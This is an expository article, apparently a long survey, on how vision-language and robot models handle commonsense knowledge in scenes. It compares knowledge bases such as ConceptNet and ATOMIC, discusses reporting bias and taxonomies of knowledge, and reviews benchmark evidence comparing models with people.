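# Commonsense knowledge in scene understanding: where vision-language models fall short of people, and how structured knowledge is given to agents

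## Scenes, models and the knowledge that images leave out

Scene understanding means grasping what is in a scene, what is happening, what could be done and what may follow. To do this, people draw on a large stock of everyday commonsense knowledge that most people share and seldom state. Artificial intelligence researchers have tried to give machines this knowledge since the early days of the field. The problem has become more practical now that models take in images as well as text, and some control robots.

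Suppose a household robot looks into a kitchen and sees a carton of milk on the counter, a pan on a lit stove, and no mug. Its owner tells it to tidy up.

Ordinary object-detection software could list the carton, the pan, the flame and their positions in the image. A person standing in the doorway would also know that milk spoils when warm, so the carton belongs in the fridge, even if the fridge is outside the picture. They would infer that the pan is hot and somebody is probably cooking, so putting it away now would be a mistake. If the cooking is over, the stove has to be turned off and the pan has to cool first. They would expect the mugs to be in a cupboard, and they would know that "tidy up" does not mean pouring the milk down the sink to clear the counter. The scene calls for declarative knowledge (facts about milk), relational knowledge (the usual place of mugs) and procedural knowledge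 (the order in which to deal with a hot pan).

Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, define commonsense knowledge as information that people typically have and that helps them make sense of everyday situations. Speakers can assume that most listeners have it, so they usually leave it out. *Acquiring and Modelling Abstract Commonsense Knowledge via Conceptualization* (2022) adds that this knowledge is defeasible, meaning that it typically holds but has exceptions. For example, the milk may be out of the fridge because the cook is about to pour it into the pan. An agent therefore needs the general expectation, but must also look at the kitchen closely enough to drop that expectation when it doesn't fit.

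### From images to words, and from words to movements

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), most frontier models, the most capable general models, are now VLMs.

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, sets out the usual steps. A visual encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for example of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then lets these vectors influence one another, so that the vector for a patch of white carton also carries information about the counter around it. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens. A connecting network converts them into the format in which the language model handles words, and the language model reads picture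 and prompt as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. For visual tokens *v*, a prompt *x* and an answer made of the pieces *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid v,x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i \mid v,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to make the texts in the training data probable under this formula. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers leave the visual tokens out of the error that training reduces, so the model is trained to predict the words but not the picture. At this stage, the model learns from an image whatever helps it predict the accompanying text. If a photograph of a pan on a flame is captioned "my new kitchen", that example does little to teach the model that the pan is hot.

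A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that developers have trained further on robot data so that it outputs movements. The name comes from *RT-2*, by Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind. They wrote every robot action as eight whole numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the opening of the gripper and one to signal that the task is finished. They divided each continuous quantity into 256 steps and assigned each step a token from the model's existing vocabulary. The model could then output a movement as a short piece of text, in answer to a question about what the robot should do next.

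The robot data came from 13 robots that had worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues mixed it with the web images and texts from the VLM's original training, because models trained on the mixture handled new situations better than models trained further on robot data alone. They hoped that knowledge from the web would carry over into action, and it partly did. When they had the model reason in words before moving, it could identify a rock as an improvised hammer. The web knowledge changed which object the robot reached for, but the robot's physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data.

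Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* that building on a VLM has since become the standard design. They reserve the term VLA for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes a VLM that only chooses from ready-made skills such as "pick up" or "open". Such a VLM still needs the same commonsense knowledge about things like milk and hot pans.

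*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that illustrates the current design. It combines a VLM with four billion parameters (weights) and an "action expert", a smaller network that takes the VLM's internal activity as input and generates a short run of upcoming movements. The model receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, a task such as "clean the kitchen" and, usually, a narrower subtask such as "open the fridge door". It can follow open-ended instructions in kitchens that were not in its training data, and it can load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coaches it step by step. The subtasks come from a person or from a second, high-level model. Much of the common sense needed to "tidy up" seems to lie in choosing these subtasks, since someone or something has to decide that the milk goes into the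 fridge before the robot needs to open the door.

### Knowledge in weights and knowledge in a store

A VLM or VLA stores what it has learned across billions of numerical weights, with no separate entry for milk that someone could look up. A knowledge base instead stores explicit statements that people and programs can look up, read and edit. Its usual unit is the triple, a statement of the form (thing, relation, thing). ConceptNet, a large commonsense knowledge base that draws mostly on contributions from the public, uses 34 relations. Ilievski and colleagues quote one of its triples, (food, capable of, go rotten). A triple for the missing mug might be (mug, located at, kitchen cupboard).

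A scene graph also consists of objects and relations, but it describes one observed scene. For the kitchen it would contain (milk, on, counter) and (pan, on, stove). Visual Genome, a collection of images whose objects and relations were described by crowd workers, supplies statements such as (food, on, plate). The scene graph records where this carton of milk is now, while the knowledge base describes milk in general. To use both, a system has to link the carton it sees to the entry for milk, a step researchers call grounding. The mug does not appear in the scene graph, so the system has to work out where to look for it from the owner's request and general knowledge, which can come from a knowledge store or the model's weights.

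The best-known attempt to write common sense down is Cyc, a project that began in 1984 and produced the first large commonsense database. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) still see a need for something like it. They grant that language models contain enormous amounts of knowledge and that this is effective for many applications. But they object that the knowledge is implicit and the output comes without formal guarantees, whereas people can examine and verify a curated store. If a robot keeps putting milk in the cupboard because of a wrong triple, its owner can find the triple and change it. If the habit comes from the model's weights, the owner can add an instruction or train the model further, but then has to test whether the habit has gone.

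Explicit knowledge stores also have weaknesses. Chaudhri and colleagues find triples awkward, or too weak, for general-purpose knowledge, and they stress that most pieces of knowledge hold only in some contexts. It is hard to see how one triple could express that a pan may go into the cupboard once the stove is off and the metal has cooled. They add that robot builders currently create such knowledge by hand for each project. When Ilievski and colleagues reviewed test results in 2021, knowledge bases had contributed relatively little to performance on commonsense tasks compared with language models, and tended to contribute more where a model had little or no training data for the task. Explicit stores have the clear advantage that people can inspect them, but it is less certain that they make an agent perform better.

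### Why the obvious seldom reaches the training data

Models learn largely from what people have written, and people seldom write down what everyone knows. The philosopher Paul Grice expressed the reason as a maxim of conversation, which is to be as informative as necessary and no more. Someone who says that a neighbour called the firefighters to a fire does not explain what firefighters do. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the resulting mismatch between the world and its description in text.

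In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used counts from about a trillion words of web text to show that a program would be wrong to take frequency in text for frequency in the world. "Murdered" occurs about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 0.7 million. "Were late" occurs fifteen times as often as "were on time". Phrases such as "my eyes" or "her eye" occur more than 18 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" about 47,000 times, although nearly everybody has a spleen. Building a knowledge base by hand doesn't remove the danger. They repeat a story from Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, that the system once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person it had on record from that time was famous.

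They also suspect that some knowledge hardly appears in text because people are born with it or acquire it by handling things before they can talk. Examples are that solid objects tend to keep their shape and that nobody can grab a thing that is out of reach. This may well be the most useful knowledge for a robot in a kitchen.

The evidence on how much the bias harms models is more mixed than the word counts suggest. Text can imply obvious facts without stating them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass usually breaks. Some kinds of text are also more explicit than others. *Do Children Texts Hold The Key To Commonsense Knowledge?* (2022) looks to writing for children, who may still need to be told what adults take for granted. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) cites several studies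 in which models trained only on text learned a substantial amount about what things look like and how they relate in perception. Models can therefore learn some of this knowledge from text, although its scarcity makes that harder.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that language models correctly treat impossible events as improbable, because such events almost never appear in text. The models have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, since writers dwell on the unusual and pass over the ordinary. By that reasoning, a model should easily reject a stove inside a milk carton, but it might have more difficulty judging whether a carton on the counter at noon is normal or forgotten, which a tidying robot needs to do. People who rely on what others say can have the same problem. The paper cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the usual colours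 of animals match the poor colour information in sighted people's speech.

Pictures should help, because a camera records the ordinary parts of a scene as well as the remarkable ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites work in which models trained on images and text did better on visual concepts than models trained on text alone. But a VLM learns from pictures paired with words, and people wrote many of those words with the same conversational habit of leaving out the obvious. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) examines this problem in vision-language training data.

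### The gap as researchers saw it in 2021

*Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) surveys work on embodied agents, which are situated in a physical or simulated place and can move around in it or handle objects. In one of the tasks it covers, an agent has to explore a building to answer a question about it, and does better if it has the information that food is often in the fridge and parked cars are often in a garage.

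Francis and colleagues argued that much of the background information that governs how objects, agents and surroundings interact is implicit, in that people learn it through experience and rarely express it. Models had recently improved a great deal, by other means, on some tasks that depend on this information. Even on those tasks, the researchers wrote, commonsense knowledge "still represents a fundamental cognitive gap" between models and people in scene understanding, and its use in embodied tasks remained largely unexplored. They thought it reasonable to give agents structured knowledge from outside, as long as the type of knowledge suited the task and the way the system represented it.

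The evidence for the claim was weaker than its wording suggested. Francis and colleagues cite three earlier works for the gap, but elsewhere in the survey they list all three as examples from natural language processing, the study of text and speech. At this point they give no scores for people and models on the same scenes. They do report a finding more directly relevant to scene understanding, about agents that follow written directions through buildings. When experimenters hid the objects mentioned in the directions from the agents' view, the agents performed only slightly worse. They had apparently made limited use of what they saw, which is a fault in connecting words to images and not necessarily a lack of common sense.

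So the claim is best taken as a record of what informed researchers believed in 2021, two years before Brohan and colleagues named VLAs. Models have changed greatly since then, and only later evidence can show whether a gap in scene understanding remains and how much of it comes from missing commonsense knowledge.

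## Declarative, relational and procedural commonsense

The names for the types of knowledge in the kitchen come from Francis and colleagues, who give declarative, relational, procedural, sentiment and metaphorical knowledge as examples, followed by "etc." They do not define these types, but refer readers to earlier work on answering questions about text. That work, *Towards Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* (Ma, Francis and colleagues, 2019), explains the types by example. Sentiment knowledge includes the fact that rushing to the hospital makes people worried, and metaphorical knowledge includes expressions such as "time flies".

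Declarative knowledge consists of facts about what a kind of thing is, what properties it has and what tends to happen to it. Relational knowledge concerns how things are typically connected, such as where people keep them or what they are part of. Procedural knowledge concerns how to do something, including the order of the steps, what has to be true before each step and what each step changes.

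Ilievski and colleagues separate declarative from procedural knowledge by grammar. A declarative statement is unconditional, such as "windows typically consist of glass." A procedural statement is conditional, such as "if someone throws a large rock at a window, the glass typically breaks." Both kinds allow exceptions; for example, the rock would not break bulletproof glass. The test is easy to apply, but it classifies "if milk stays warm, it spoils" as procedural, although nobody is doing anything to the milk. If procedural knowledge has to be about carrying something out, that statement is declarative.

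| What a person in the kitchen doorway knows | Type |
|---|---|
| Milk spoils when warm | Declarative |
| Metal gets hot over a flame and stays hot for a while | Declarative |
| Milk belongs in the fridge, and mugs in a cupboard | Relational |
| Turn off the stove, let the pan cool, then put it away | Procedural |
| Somebody is probably cooking | No clear fit |
| "Tidy up" does not mean pouring the milk away | No clear fit |

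The guess that somebody is cooking is about a person's activity and plans, and the interpretation of "tidy up" is about what the owner would accept. Both could be forced into the declarative row as facts about people, but they fit poorly there, so Francis and colleagues were right to leave their list open.

### Two stores: ConceptNet and ATOMIC

ConceptNet stores all these types in the same format. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe a version with over 21 million triples, which connect more than 8 million words and phrases, about 1.5 million of them English. Each triple also has a weight for the strength of the statement. The relations come from a fixed core set of 36 (Ilievski and colleagues counted 34). Some typical triples are:

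- **Declarative:** (ice, HasProperty, cold)
- **Relational:** (butter, AtLocation, refrigerator), (wheel, PartOf, car)
- **Procedural:** (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license)

A program can chain ConceptNet's triples. For example, it can go from (car, UsedFor, driving) through (driving, FormOf, drive) to the licence that the driver of a car in a picture needs. But the entries are words, and mostly ambiguous. "Lead" has one main entry for all its meanings. This makes entries easy to find from text, which is ambiguous in the same way, but an image shows a particular object. A system that recognises a pan on a stove and looks up "pan" may also get information about moving a camera sideways.

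ConceptNet contains far less about kitchens than its 21 million triples suggest. Wiktionary, an online dictionary, supplied 18.1 million of them. In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) report that 90% of the 3.4 million English triples in a later version only classify things or relate words to one another. They kept 172,000 triples of everyday knowledge for their own knowledge base. In *Understanding Substructures in Commonsense Relations in ConceptNet*, Shen and Kejriwal (2022) took a random sample of four million triples across all languages and found that RelatedTo, Synonym and FormOf made up four fifths of it. AtLocation, the relation a robot would use to look for the missing mug, had 4,497 triples, and HasPrerequisite had 4,194.

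ATOMIC starts from events instead of words. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, collected 24,313 short descriptions of events from stories, books and other texts, and replaced the people in them with placeholders such as PersonX and PersonY. They then asked crowd workers what would typically come before and after each event, and how the people involved would feel. The answers form 877,108 triples with nine "if-then" relations, in which "x" stands for the person who acts and "o" for others. This is how the relations apply to the event "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee":

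| Relation | What it records | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why X does it | to be helpful |
| xNeed | What X has to do first | put the coffee in the filter |
| xAttr | How X comes across | helpful, deferential |
| xReact | How X feels afterwards | *pleased* |
| xWant | What X wants to do next | add cream and sugar |
| xEffect | What happens to X | gets thanked |
| oReact | How others feel | appreciative, grateful |
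| oWant | What others want to do next | *drink the coffee* |
| oEffect | What happens to others | *Y feels more awake* |

The entries in italics are invented illustrations in the same style, and the rest are examples that Sap and colleagues give for this event.

Hwang and colleagues later combined ATOMIC, their selection from ConceptNet and new material into ATOMIC 2020, which has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. Two of the added relations matter for scenes. ObjectUse records what people can do with an object, and HinderedBy records what may get in the way of an event, as when an allergy stops someone from adopting a cat. Crowd workers accepted about 91% of a random sample from ATOMIC 2020 as true at least some of the time, compared with about 89% each for the original ATOMIC and the commonsense part of ConceptNet. An agent that relies on any of these stores is therefore likely to retrieve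 some false information.

### What a stored procedure needs

Francis and colleagues describe planning in terms of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, an initial state and a goal state. A solution is a sequence of actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ that leads from the initial state to the goal. To check whether a sequence works, a program needs more detail about each action. In the classical approach to planning, a state is a set of facts, and every action has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes:

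$$\text{pre}(a_t)\subseteq s_{t-1},\qquad s_t=(s_{t-1}\setminus \text{del}(a_t))\cup \text{add}(a_t)$$

The preconditions of each action have to be among the facts that hold just before it. The next state is the old one without the deleted facts and with the added ones. For the hot pan, a stored procedure might look like this:

| Step | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the stove | The cooking is over | The flame goes out |
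| Let the pan cool | The flame is out | After some minutes, the pan is cool |
| Put the pan in the cupboard | The pan is cool and clean | The pan is in the cupboard and no longer on the stove |

Here the program can work out the order of the steps from their conditions, because putting the pan away has a condition that only cooling meets. It can also detect a missing step. If the pan is dirty, nothing in the procedure makes it clean, so the program has to find a way to wash it.

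A single triple holds much less of this. The triple (put pan away, HasPrerequisite, let pan cool) would store one link in the chain, but not what either action changes. ConceptNet has relations for the first and last parts of an event, but its general relation for parts, HasSubevent, doesn't record position, so the order of two or more middle steps is lost unless other triples supply it. ATOMIC 2020 has the relations IsBefore and IsAfter to record order.

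Alternatives are also hard to represent as triples. Sap and colleagues mention that someone who drinks coffee may first have needed to brew it or buy it, and they treat both answers as likely. If the answers are stored as two xNeed triples, they look like two requirements, and a robot that follows them literally might both brew and buy coffee.

Even the planning scheme lacks a type of condition it needs, one that must hold for the whole duration of a step. One of Ma and colleagues' examples of procedural knowledge is that the electricity should be off while someone repairs a switch. If the program checks this only at the start, it would allow someone to turn the power back on halfway through.

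### Where the types run together

Relational knowledge overlaps the most with the other types. "People keep mugs in cupboards" relates mugs to cupboards, but it is also a fact about mugs. Ma and colleagues appear to treat relational knowledge as part of declarative knowledge, alongside facts such as "the sky is blue" and classifications such as "cats are mammals". Their examples also show that it is close to procedural knowledge. They count "handwriting requires a hand and a writing instrument" as relational, but "one needs an oven before baking cakes" as procedural. Both sentences name things an activity requires, and it is hard to see a difference between them apart from the word "before".

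Relational knowledge seems best treated as a subset of declarative knowledge, with its own name because agents use it differently. For example, knowing that milk spoils helps a robot interpret a carton it sees, while knowing where mugs are usually kept helps it find one that is out of view.

ATOMIC is harder to classify. Ma and colleagues describe it as focused on procedural knowledge. Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2022) repeat this description in *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering* and add that ATOMIC records the states before and after an event. This account fits the coffee in the filter but hardly fits "deferential". Ma and colleagues also write that ATOMIC focuses on folk psychology, people's everyday understanding of one another's thoughts and feelings.

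ATOMIC's nine original relations mostly cover folk psychology. In the version enlarged by Hwang and colleagues, they have about 924,000 triples. Around 14% of these describe what a person has to do first (xNeed), and 21% describe what happens afterwards to the people involved. The remaining 65% concern motives, wishes, feelings and character. Even the xNeed triples aren't always useful as instructions. For "X runs out of steam", one entry is "do something tiring". ATOMIC would probably help a household robot more with guessing what the cook wants next than with clearing the stove.

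Hwang and colleagues call the content of their store declarative, which fits an older distinction in psychology between declarative and procedural knowledge. Procedural knowledge consists of skills, such as riding a bicycle, that people can have without being able to describe them. A written recipe is declarative by this standard because it consists of statements. Someone can know every step of an omelette recipe and still lack the skill to fold the omelette without tearing it.

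In work on knowledge bases, procedural knowledge normally means the steps of a task. A robot also needs the physical skill to carry out those steps, which a store of statements can't supply. Web knowledge likewise changed which objects the robot model RT-2 chose, but not its physical skills.

Affordances, the actions that a scene or object makes possible for a particular agent, don't fit into a single triple. Hwang and colleagues present ObjectUse, the largest relation in their store with 165,590 triples, as knowledge of affordances. They asked crowd workers which objects an event requires and what people can do with those objects. In a separate round they asked for creative but feasible uses, so the uses for a popcorn bucket include holding popcorn and being worn as a hat.

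These triples connect an object with an action but leave out who is acting. A person shouldn't lift a hot pan by its metal handle with a bare hand, but a robot with a steel gripper may be able to. A robot with a suction cup may be unable to lift the pan even when it is cold. A fuller statement would need at least three arguments, such as affords(pan, lifting, steel gripper), along with the pan's current state. ObjectUse comes from people's answers about human activities, so the unstated actor in its triples has a human body.

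### Thirteen dimensions and seven domains

Ilievski and colleagues instead surveyed 20 existing sources of commonsense knowledge and grouped their relations by hand into 13 "dimensions". The counts below are the triples they found in ConceptNet and ATOMIC, in thousands.

| Dimension | Example | ConceptNet | ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "foodie" derives from "food" | 704 | – |
| Similarity | "dish" can mean "food" | 255 | – |
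| Distinctness | food differs from drink | 22 | – |
| Taxonomic | comfort food is a kind of food | 244 | – |
| Part-whole | a car may have a sunroof | 19 | – |
| Spatial | butter is in the refrigerator | 28 | – |
| Creation | baking produces a cake | 0.3 | – |
| Utility | food provides nourishment | 69 | – |
| Desire or goal | people want regular access to food | 20 | 244 |
| Quality | ice is cold | 9 | 143 |
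| Comparative | home cooking is healthier than fast food | – | – |
| Temporal | eating may begin with cooking | 71 | 346 |
| Relational-other | food has something to do with refrigerators | 1,969 | – |

More than half of ConceptNet's English triples are in the "relational-other" group, which is mostly a catch-all for connections of an unspecified kind. This is not the relational knowledge that a robot needs to find a mug. From "food is related to refrigerator", for example, a robot can't tell whether food belongs inside the refrigerator or on top of it.

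The dimensions are useful for comparing stores and for choosing which triples to give a model. For example, they show that ATOMIC has no locations and that WebChild, a store that a program extracted from web pages, has the most among the sources with counts, though with much noise. The dimensions also make it easier to spot when two stores contain the same statement under different relation names. Such overlap was small. ConceptNet and the dictionary WordNet shared 2.1% of their combined triples when compared by their original relations, and 2.6% when compared by dimension.

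The categories are less uniform than the table suggests. Ilievski and colleagues assigned each relation to one dimension but acknowledge that this doesn't always work. AtLocation counts as spatial, but some of its triples, such as the one that places Boston in Massachusetts, are closer to part-whole relations. The temporal dimension includes the feelings that follow an event, and this inflates ATOMIC's figure for that dimension.

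Ilievski and colleagues also used two language models to turn the triples into vectors, then grouped the triples by the similarity of their vectors. Agreement between these groups and the dimensions was low, at about 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance. The researchers had expected this, because a triple's dimension depends only on its relation, whereas its vector also reflects the things the relation connects.

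The relations themselves are also imprecise. Shen and Kejriwal found distinct clusters of meaning within single ConceptNet relations, such as HasContext. In an earlier paper, *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020), they reported that different relations overlap. They trained a program to represent the triples as vectors, and the vectors for what people desire were almost indistinguishable from those for what people do not desire, although another trained model could separate them. A finer list of relations would help with the clusters, but any division that sorts triples by relation alone will still have some overlap.

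A division that starts from existing stores can also miss whatever nobody has stored. Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, start from what an agent has to decide. They use "commonsense knowledge" for knowledge that can affect which action is appropriate in a situation, and group it into seven domains to organise a test of robot models:

- **Physical:** materials, states of objects, spatial relations, affordances and what causes what
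- **Temporal:** what is happening, in what order, for how long and towards which goal
- **Quantitative:** counting, measuring, and whether there is enough space, time or material
- **Biological:** living things and their needs, injury, food safety and allergies
- **Social:** people's roles, emotions, intentions and relationships
- **Normative:** safety rules, obligations, customs and what is appropriate in a context
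- **Cultural:** well-known people, symbols and conventions

In the kitchen example, the spoiling milk is now a food safety issue, and the hot pan is both a physical fact and a risk of injury. The two items that had no clear type can now be classified, the guess about the cook as temporal and social, and pouring the milk away to clear the counter as a normative mistake. This division also includes a question missing from the others, whether the fridge has room for the carton.

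Kachaev and colleagues say their domains are not a universal taxonomy or a strict partition, and they expect one task to draw on several. Their list is useful for checking whether a test has left out some area of life. It is less useful for deciding how to store knowledge, since the physical domain alone contains facts, typical locations and affordances, which call for different formats. The list also stretches the idea of common sense. One category in their test is recognising celebrities, which is very different from knowing that milk spoils.

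Dividing knowledge into declarative, relational and procedural kinds helps an agent because the division reflects how the knowledge is used. An agent needs different help to interpret something, find something or carry out an action, though the same sentence can sometimes serve two of these purposes.

### The matching thesis

Ma and colleagues argue that outside knowledge helps a model only when the type of knowledge fits the type of question. They conclude that developers should first identify what a task requires, then choose a knowledge base, and then choose how to connect it to the model. Francis and colleagues apply this idea to embodied agents and add that the knowledge must also suit its representation.

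The two conditions can fail separately. Knowing where mugs are kept helps a system find a mug but doesn't help it with a hot pan, however well that knowledge is stored. Oltramari and colleagues give an example in which the knowledge is on the right topic but represented too coarsely. A test asks how to wear a shawl, and the possible answers are to place it on your shoulders or under them. The triple (shawl, AtLocation, shoulders) has the right objects and the right kind of relation, but it isn't enough to choose between the answers, because AtLocation doesn't distinguish "on" from "under". A procedure for a hot pan would have the same weakness if it were split into triples that left out the effects of its steps.

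Part of the thesis is almost obvious, since irrelevant facts seldom help. The stronger claim is that the type of knowledge is a good guide to its relevance, so a developer can tell in advance which store will help. To test that claim, researchers have to decide what type of knowledge each task needs before they see the results. Otherwise they can label each store a match or a mismatch according to whether it helped.

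The choice of test also matters. Ma and colleagues used two tests, and ConceptNet was bound to fit one of them, CommonsenseQA, because crowd workers wrote its questions from ConceptNet triples. The repeated statements of the thesis are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because Francis is an author of all three works and Ma and Oltramari are authors of two.

Knowledge whose type suits both the task and the representation may still not improve a model's performance. If the model's weights already contain the usual place of mugs in a usable form, a triple with the same information adds nothing.

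## What counts as a gap between models and people

It makes sense to check that a model lacks a piece of knowledge before supplying it. *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the 2021 view of Francis and colleagues that vision models often lack the commonsense understanding people apply to complex scenes. Also in 2026, two psychologists found that current VLMs describe complicated social scenes about as well as the best human describers. Both can be right because researchers compare models with people in at least three ways, and "human level" means something different in each.

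Most tests measure accuracy, the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the one the test's makers count as correct. The human baseline is the share that people get right, usually averaged over a few participants. It falls below 100% when people make mistakes or disagree with the test's makers.

For open answers, such as a one-sentence description, researchers can measure how similar a model's answer is to the best human answer. They score other people's answers the same way, so the human baseline is a range, from answers that nearly match the best one to answers that miss the point.

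Researchers can also treat the model as one more participant and compare it with the whole distribution of human answers. A model at the median does better than half the people. A related measure, human-calibrated distance, scales the difference between a model's answers and people's by how much people differ from one another.

Suppose 70 out of 100 people think somebody is cooking in the kitchen with the milk and the pan, and 30 think somebody went out and forgot the stove. If a model gives the second answer, it is wrong if the answer key is "cooking", and it is fairly far from the best description, but it is well within the range of human opinion.

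### Visual Commonsense Reasoning

*From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a test with 290,000 multiple-choice questions about 110,000 film scenes. In one scene, a server brings plates to a table in a diner, and a guest looks at her while pointing at another guest. A person sees at once that he is telling her who ordered the pancakes. The system has to choose the correct answer from four options, then the correct justification from another four. A question counts toward the main score only if both choices are right, so random guessing scores 6.25%.

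In earlier datasets, people had written the wrong options too, and models could often spot them by their style without reading the question. Zellers and colleagues instead used each correct answer three more times, as a wrong option for other questions. To decide whether the answer *r*ⱼ should serve as a wrong option for question *q*ᵢ, whose correct answer is *r*ᵢ, a program computed the weight

$$W_{i,j}=\log P_{\text{rel}}(q_i,r_j)+\lambda\,\log\bigl(1-P_{\text{sim}}(r_i,r_j)\bigr)$$

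Here *P*rel is a language model's estimate that the option is relevant to the question, and *P*sim is another model's estimate that it means the same as the correct answer. The program chose the pairings with the highest total weight, which gave wrong options that suit the question but differ from the right answer. A larger λ makes the wrong options differ more from the right answer, which makes the test easier for people. Zellers and colleagues tried several values on crowd workers and picked one at which people scored above 90%, so the high human baseline is partly a result of that choice.

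The official leaderboard, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, records how the gap closed. These are some of its entries, in percent:

| Entry | Date | Answer | Justification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| BERT, a language model that saw no images | Nov 2018 | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| R2C, built by Zellers and colleagues | Nov 2018 | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| UNITER-large, ten models combined | Sep 2019 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 66.8 |
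| MerlotReserve-Large | Nov 2021 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted with four examples | Mar 2023 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 56.2 |
| GPT4RoI | Sep 2023 | 89.4 | 91.0 | 81.6 |
| OV-Grounding | Jul 2024 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 |
| People | 2018 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

OV-Grounding, from an anonymous team, matched the human score in July 2024 and ranks first. More recent scores come from a changed version of the test. In *MMCOMET*, Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026) gave models the question but not the correct answer and had them choose the justification, to prevent shortcuts. Three open models, with 8 to 38 billion parameters and no added knowledge, scored between 65.3% and 73.8%. These scores can't be compared with the human baseline of 93%, because people in the original test saw the correct answer before they chose a justification.

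The table gives some reason to doubt that VCR's justifications show whether a system answered "for the right reasons", as intended. In every row, the score for getting both choices right is within about a point of the product of the scores for the answer and the justification. For people, 0.91 × 0.93 is 0.85. So a system that had picked the right answer was hardly more likely than usual to pick the right justification. If both choices depended on understanding the same scene, they would probably be right or wrong together more often. VCR looks more like two separate tests, and this seems to be true for people as well.

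### A decade of scene descriptions

Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had models write free-form descriptions of scenes. Ten research assistants collected 100 film stills that raise questions about social interactions or complex behaviour. Another 100 images were a random sample from MS-COCO, a standard collection of mostly simple scenes, such as a surfer on a wave.

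For each image, 20 crowd workers wrote a description, and 50 other workers voted on which descriptions fitted best. The description with the most votes became the gold standard. From the remaining 19, the researchers kept the top four and the bottom four as two human baselines.

They tested nine models. Four predate the current type of VLM, starting with UDC, a 2017 captioning model. The other five are GPT-4, an early Gemini, GPT4-o1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. These five had to guess in one sentence what might be happening and leave out objects that don't help explain it.

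To compare a description with the gold standard, Murlidaran and Eckstein had GPT or Gemini software turn each sentence into a vector of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

On the MS-COCO images, the four older models did about as well as the bottom-ranked people, and on the film stills they did much worse. All five newer models came close to the top-ranked people on both sets. One film still shows a boy getting an injection. A person described him laughing and yelping with pain while the nurse chuckles. UDC described only a boy in a baseball hat and a man. A GPT model did much better, describing a medical professional giving an injection to a young patient who seems to react "energetically", but its description left out the humor.

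Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the errors into five types. For the newer models, they did this by asking follow-up questions, such as what, if anything, the person next to the wall was holding. For each type, they then averaged the similarity to the gold standard over all descriptions with that error.

| Error | Example or meaning | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None found | – | 0.71 |
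| Detection | Overlooks a flashlight | 0.41 |
| Recognition | Takes a doorway for a mirror | 0.41 |
| Hallucination | Mentions a frisbee that isn't there | 0.38 |
| Scene understanding | Recognises a hospital ward but leaves it out | 0.47 |
| Spatial dependence | Relies on other parts of the image than people do | 0.56 |

The newer models made few errors of the first four types. Spatial dependence errors on the film stills became rarer over the years but remained noticeable. To find them, the researchers covered about a third of each image at a time, in three positions, and collected new descriptions from models and from 60 people. If covering the left third greatly changes people's descriptions but barely changes the model's, the model must be getting its information from elsewhere. The researchers counted an error when a model's pattern of changes across the three positions correlated with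 people's patterns at least two standard deviations less than those patterns correlated with one another. Each pattern has only three values, so a single result is rather noisy and the overall trend is more reliable.

The result for the newer models is strong, with two reservations. Murlidaran and Eckstein showed that their similarity score agrees with human raters, but they used descriptions from three of the older models, where the differences are crude. The score may be worse at distinguishing an adequate description from an excellent one. Their "scene understanding" errors are also narrower than the name suggests, since they cover only objects that a model recognised but left out. A model that names every object but mistakes a rescue for a robbery would make none of the five errors, though its similarity score should still fall.

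### From matching scores to human common sense

A model that matches people on such a test may or may not have human common sense. The argument that it does needs several premises:

1. The model scores as well as people on the test.
2. It did not meet the test's images or answers during training.
3. It could not reach that score without looking at the scene and applying everyday knowledge to it.
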